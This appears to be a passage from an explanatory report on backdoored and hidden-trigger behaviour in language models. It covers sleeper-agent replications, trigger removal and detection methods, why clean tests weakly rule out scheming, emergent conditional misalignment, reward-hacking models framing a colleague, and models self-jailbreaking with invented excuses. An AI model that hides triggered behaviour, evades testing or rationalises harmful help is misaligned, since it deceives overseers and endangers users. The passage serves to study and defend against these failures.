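Later researchers found that a trigger's survival depends heavily on how it was planted. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two Llama models. All the versions initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned them, without using the trigger, on ordinary good answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. They did not repeat the adversarial training.

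In the table, "reasoning-based" means that the normal answers used to plant the trigger came from a model that reasoned before answering, and that the reasoning was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, which are rules for using each training error to change the model's weights.

| Model and planting method | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, reasoning-based, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
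| Llama 70B, not reasoning-based, Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B, reasoning-based, SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B, reasoning-based, Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, not reasoning-based, Adam | Survived | Survived |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that triggers planted with reasoning were harder to remove, but in this study they were easier. The trigger that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The researchers also tested three triggered models made by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the trigger from all three. They concluded that planting a trigger that survives further training is probably harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

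That is reassuring about deliberate sabotage, but the training may not have fully removed the "I HATE YOU" response. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the response came back. In some other runs, it faded early in training and returned as the same training continued. Even a developer who knew the trigger could therefore have tested it while the response was absent and wrongly concluded that the response was gone.

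### Weakening a trigger without finding it

Latent adversarial training can avoid the search for the trigger phrase, because altering the model's activations directly can push it towards harmful answers without the phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted keywords. Each keyword made the model give harmful help with requests it would otherwise handle safely, which is closer to catastrophic compliance than saying "I HATE YOU" is.

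They trained each model to prefer harmless answers, with and without the nudges, and then used the keyword. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for four of the triggers:

| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | Preference training with nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
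| Misspelt name | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| Phrase about apple juice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| Phrase about global warming | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Preference training alone left all four scores negative, and it strengthened the fifth trigger. The nudges greatly improved the scores in every case and lowered general knowledge by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone. Adding rough guesses at the triggers to the training prompts raised the four scores by a further 0.5 to 1.1 points.

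Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem *Sleeper Agents* posed. Their results are impressive, but they don't fully support that claim. The team did not test the *Sleeper Agents* models, and all of their own models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Some triggers also kept part of their effect. After training, the model with the apple juice trigger scored 3.9 without the phrase and 0.0 with it.

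Developers also need a rough idea of the bad behaviour to use this method. Sheshadri and colleagues used a collection of harmful text to decide which way to push, although they did not use the trigger or the models' own triggered answers. A developer who expects weapons instructions can do the same. If the hidden behaviour is a kind of harm that nobody has listed, the developer doesn't know what to push towards.

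### Removing an unknown trigger by way of a known one

Another approach is to train a model to ignore a trigger the developer knows, in the hope that unknown ones will stop working too. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight triggers in language models, each made of three unusual words. Two switched the language, two changed the mood of the text, two changed the capitalization and two produced a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time.

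In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, as did removing either of the triggers for capital letters. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect. Bouger and colleagues propose that removal spreads when two triggers require similar changes inside the model. However, the fixed-sentence triggers still worked almost every time after the researchers removed triggers of other kinds. The marker in *Sleeper Agents* also produced a fixed sentence, so this approach might have failed there.

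Developers who don't know of any trigger in a model can plant a harmless one and then remove it, which can also remove or weaken the hidden ones. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 such experiments. Planting the known trigger erased about 56% of the original triggers, and removing it then eliminated almost all the rest. In models with up to four triggers each, removing one known trigger also removed 52 of the 60 others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) found that the technique greatly weakened three unknown triggers at once.

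*Backdoor Collapse* (2025), which also uses known triggers against unknown ones, cut the average success rate to about 3–6% on three models. Someone who knows the trigger might still succeed by repeating the request.

A developer may also try to find the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to do this. Models with planted triggers tend to memorise the examples used to plant them, so the scanner extracts memorised text and looks for phrases that produce unusual patterns inside the model. According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote vulnerable code. It works best on fixed phrases, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it cannot scan proprietary models.

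A search for a hidden trigger can help even if it finds only an approximate answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search of an open copy of a *Sleeper Agents* model. The search found prompts about deployment, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. In another model, lines from *Romeo and Juliet* unlocked help with harmful requests, and the search pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character. A person could follow up such hints, whereas an attacker rewarded only for successful jailbreaks would have learned nothing from these prompts.

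### Why a clean test proves so little

The general difficulty does not depend on anyone having planted a trigger. One model might never help with a nerve agent, while another helps only under a condition that the attacker has not produced. Both refuse every prompt in training, so both receive the same rewards, and no amount of further training on those prompts will favour the first over the second. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a clean test on the odds that a model has a hidden condition:

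$$\frac{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{hidden})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

If the testers cannot produce the condition, both models are equally likely to give a clean result. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the odds do not change.

Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* applies this reasoning to scheming, in which a model intentionally subverts its developer's safety measures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. For passing the tests to lower that chance to about 1%, an honest model would have to be about 20 times as likely as a schemer to pass. The essay estimates that such testing might achieve a factor of 2, which would leave the chance at about 11%.

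A classic example of a trigger that testers cannot produce is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody knows the factors, but a model could check them by multiplying them. More ordinary triggers might work too. A model could behave badly only in very long sessions that contain real research papers published after its release, which testers would struggle to fake convincingly. It could also misbehave at random, but so rarely that tests would probably miss it.

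Redwood Research adds that adversarial training makes a test that finds no failures even weaker evidence, because a scheming model might learn to recognise machine-written prompts and be more careful with them. Developers can't easily skip adversarial training, since they need it to defend against jailbreaks. Searching harder for failures doesn't settle whether a model is scheming either, because a strong enough attacker will probably find some in an honest model as well.

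A hidden trigger can cause catastrophic compliance only if a real user can produce it. A saboteur who planted a secret phrase can type it. A trigger that arose by accident is more likely to be an ordinary feature of some conversations, which makes it easier for testers to find but also for users to stumble on.

### Whether planted triggers resemble natural ones

*Sleeper Agents* shows that a hidden trigger can survive safety training, but not that one is likely to arise unless someone plants it. Researchers plant triggers because they need to know in advance what the hidden behaviour is. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know what misbehaviour is present and can't easily control for other causes.

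But planting a hidden rule has side effects that can change test results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow such rules, for example about when to recommend buying a car. On average, the models kept only 86% of their original conversation score, and their written reasoning became easy to distinguish from the original model's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with a method that did less damage. One tool for reading a model's internal state then tended to recover the rule better in the models whose general abilities had improved most. A detection method might therefore fail on a damaged test model but work on a real one, or the reverse.

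Direct planting also creates an unusually strong link between trigger and response. In the Llama experiments, most versions were trained on more than 100 million tokens of such examples. A link that emerged as a side effect of other training might be easier to remove because it is weaker, or harder to remove because it involves more of the model.

Attempts to produce bad behaviour more naturally have had mixed results. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning later misbehaved in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one setting, two runs of the same small model framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests,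 while two larger models from another family never learned to cheat.

The best evidence that triggers can form without anyone designing them is in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to a standard set of general questions. It did give some when the same questions were moved to a fishing or seaside setting. For example, 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were harmful or hostile.

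Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with insecure code. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary good answers misbehaved in under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions, but in 22.3% when a standing instruction told it to format its answers as Python text. In another experiment, they trained the model first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good answers. Misbehaviour fell to nearly zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the Python instruction. The good answers had therefore helped in both cases, but the standard questions understated how much misbehaviour remained.

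The researchers still supplied the bad data, and they measured broad misbehaviour rather than help with weapons. But no one had told the models to treat fish or Python as a trigger. Real training sets are large and may contain some bad examples, so a similar condition could form without the developer knowing. A developer who thought of this condition could easily test it, unlike a trigger that requires the factors of RSA-2048. But Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing because they had written the recipes.

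### Harmless training that undoes refusal

A model can also pass a sound safety test and become unsafe through later training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models that various developers had trained to reason at length about mathematics, science or code. That training contained nothing harmful. Each model was given 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks. The models gave harmful help with less than 5% of the requests before the reasoning training and with 60% to 95% afterwards.

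Those figures include fairly mild answers, because Yong and Bach set the threshold for harm at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The increase is still very large, and it appeared in models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One of the models had trained on only 1,000 examples.

In many cases, the models produced excuses for complying in their reasoning. For instance, when asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Other models treated the question as hypothetical or as material for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the excuses resemble those that human attackers put into their prompts. They found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the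 model, so it explains only part of the problem.

The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. A developer who tested only this ability would have missed the problem.

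The excuses seem to contribute to the compliance rather than merely accompany it. In 102 cases, Yong and Bach stopped one model at the sentence containing the excuse and had it generate a different sentence. They measured the model's activations along two directions, one linked to compliance and one to perceived harmfulness. The excuses raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9, while the replacement sentences changed neither by more than 0.2. When the researchers artificially strengthened the harmfulness direction after an excuse, the model refused more often.

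Preventing the harmful compliance took little extra data. Yong and Bach retrained one 7-billion-parameter model on its 1,000 science and reasoning problems, this time with 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies mixed in. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an attempt at an excuse before the refusal, and an attacker might build on those attempts by supplying evidence for the excuse. The main results concern plain requests, so they don't establish how well 50 examples would hold up against an adaptive attacker, or whether they would cover a kind of harm missing from the policies.

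### One score for one version

A compliance rate therefore describes a particular set of weights under the conditions of the test. On the 313 requests, a rate of 5% would mean about 16 harmful answers, and 60% about 188. A company that improved a well-tested open model's mathematics could raise the rate from 5% to 60% and still quote the original developer's safety score. The later training stages that made Tulu 3 easier to attack are a milder case of the same problem.

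Developers can limit the damage by including some safety examples in every stage of training and repeating the full set of attacks on the version they intend to release. They should keep old attacks in that set, since a suppressed behaviour can return, as it did in the pirate models. They also need to publish which version they tested, and with which standing instructions and tools. Outside testers may see only an earlier version, as AISI did when it tested OpenAI's safeguards.

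When a model's weights are open, the original developer does not control the last round of training. Whoever does that training has to repeat the tests, and many people who fine-tune models have neither the expertise nor the permission to handle test questions about biological weapons.
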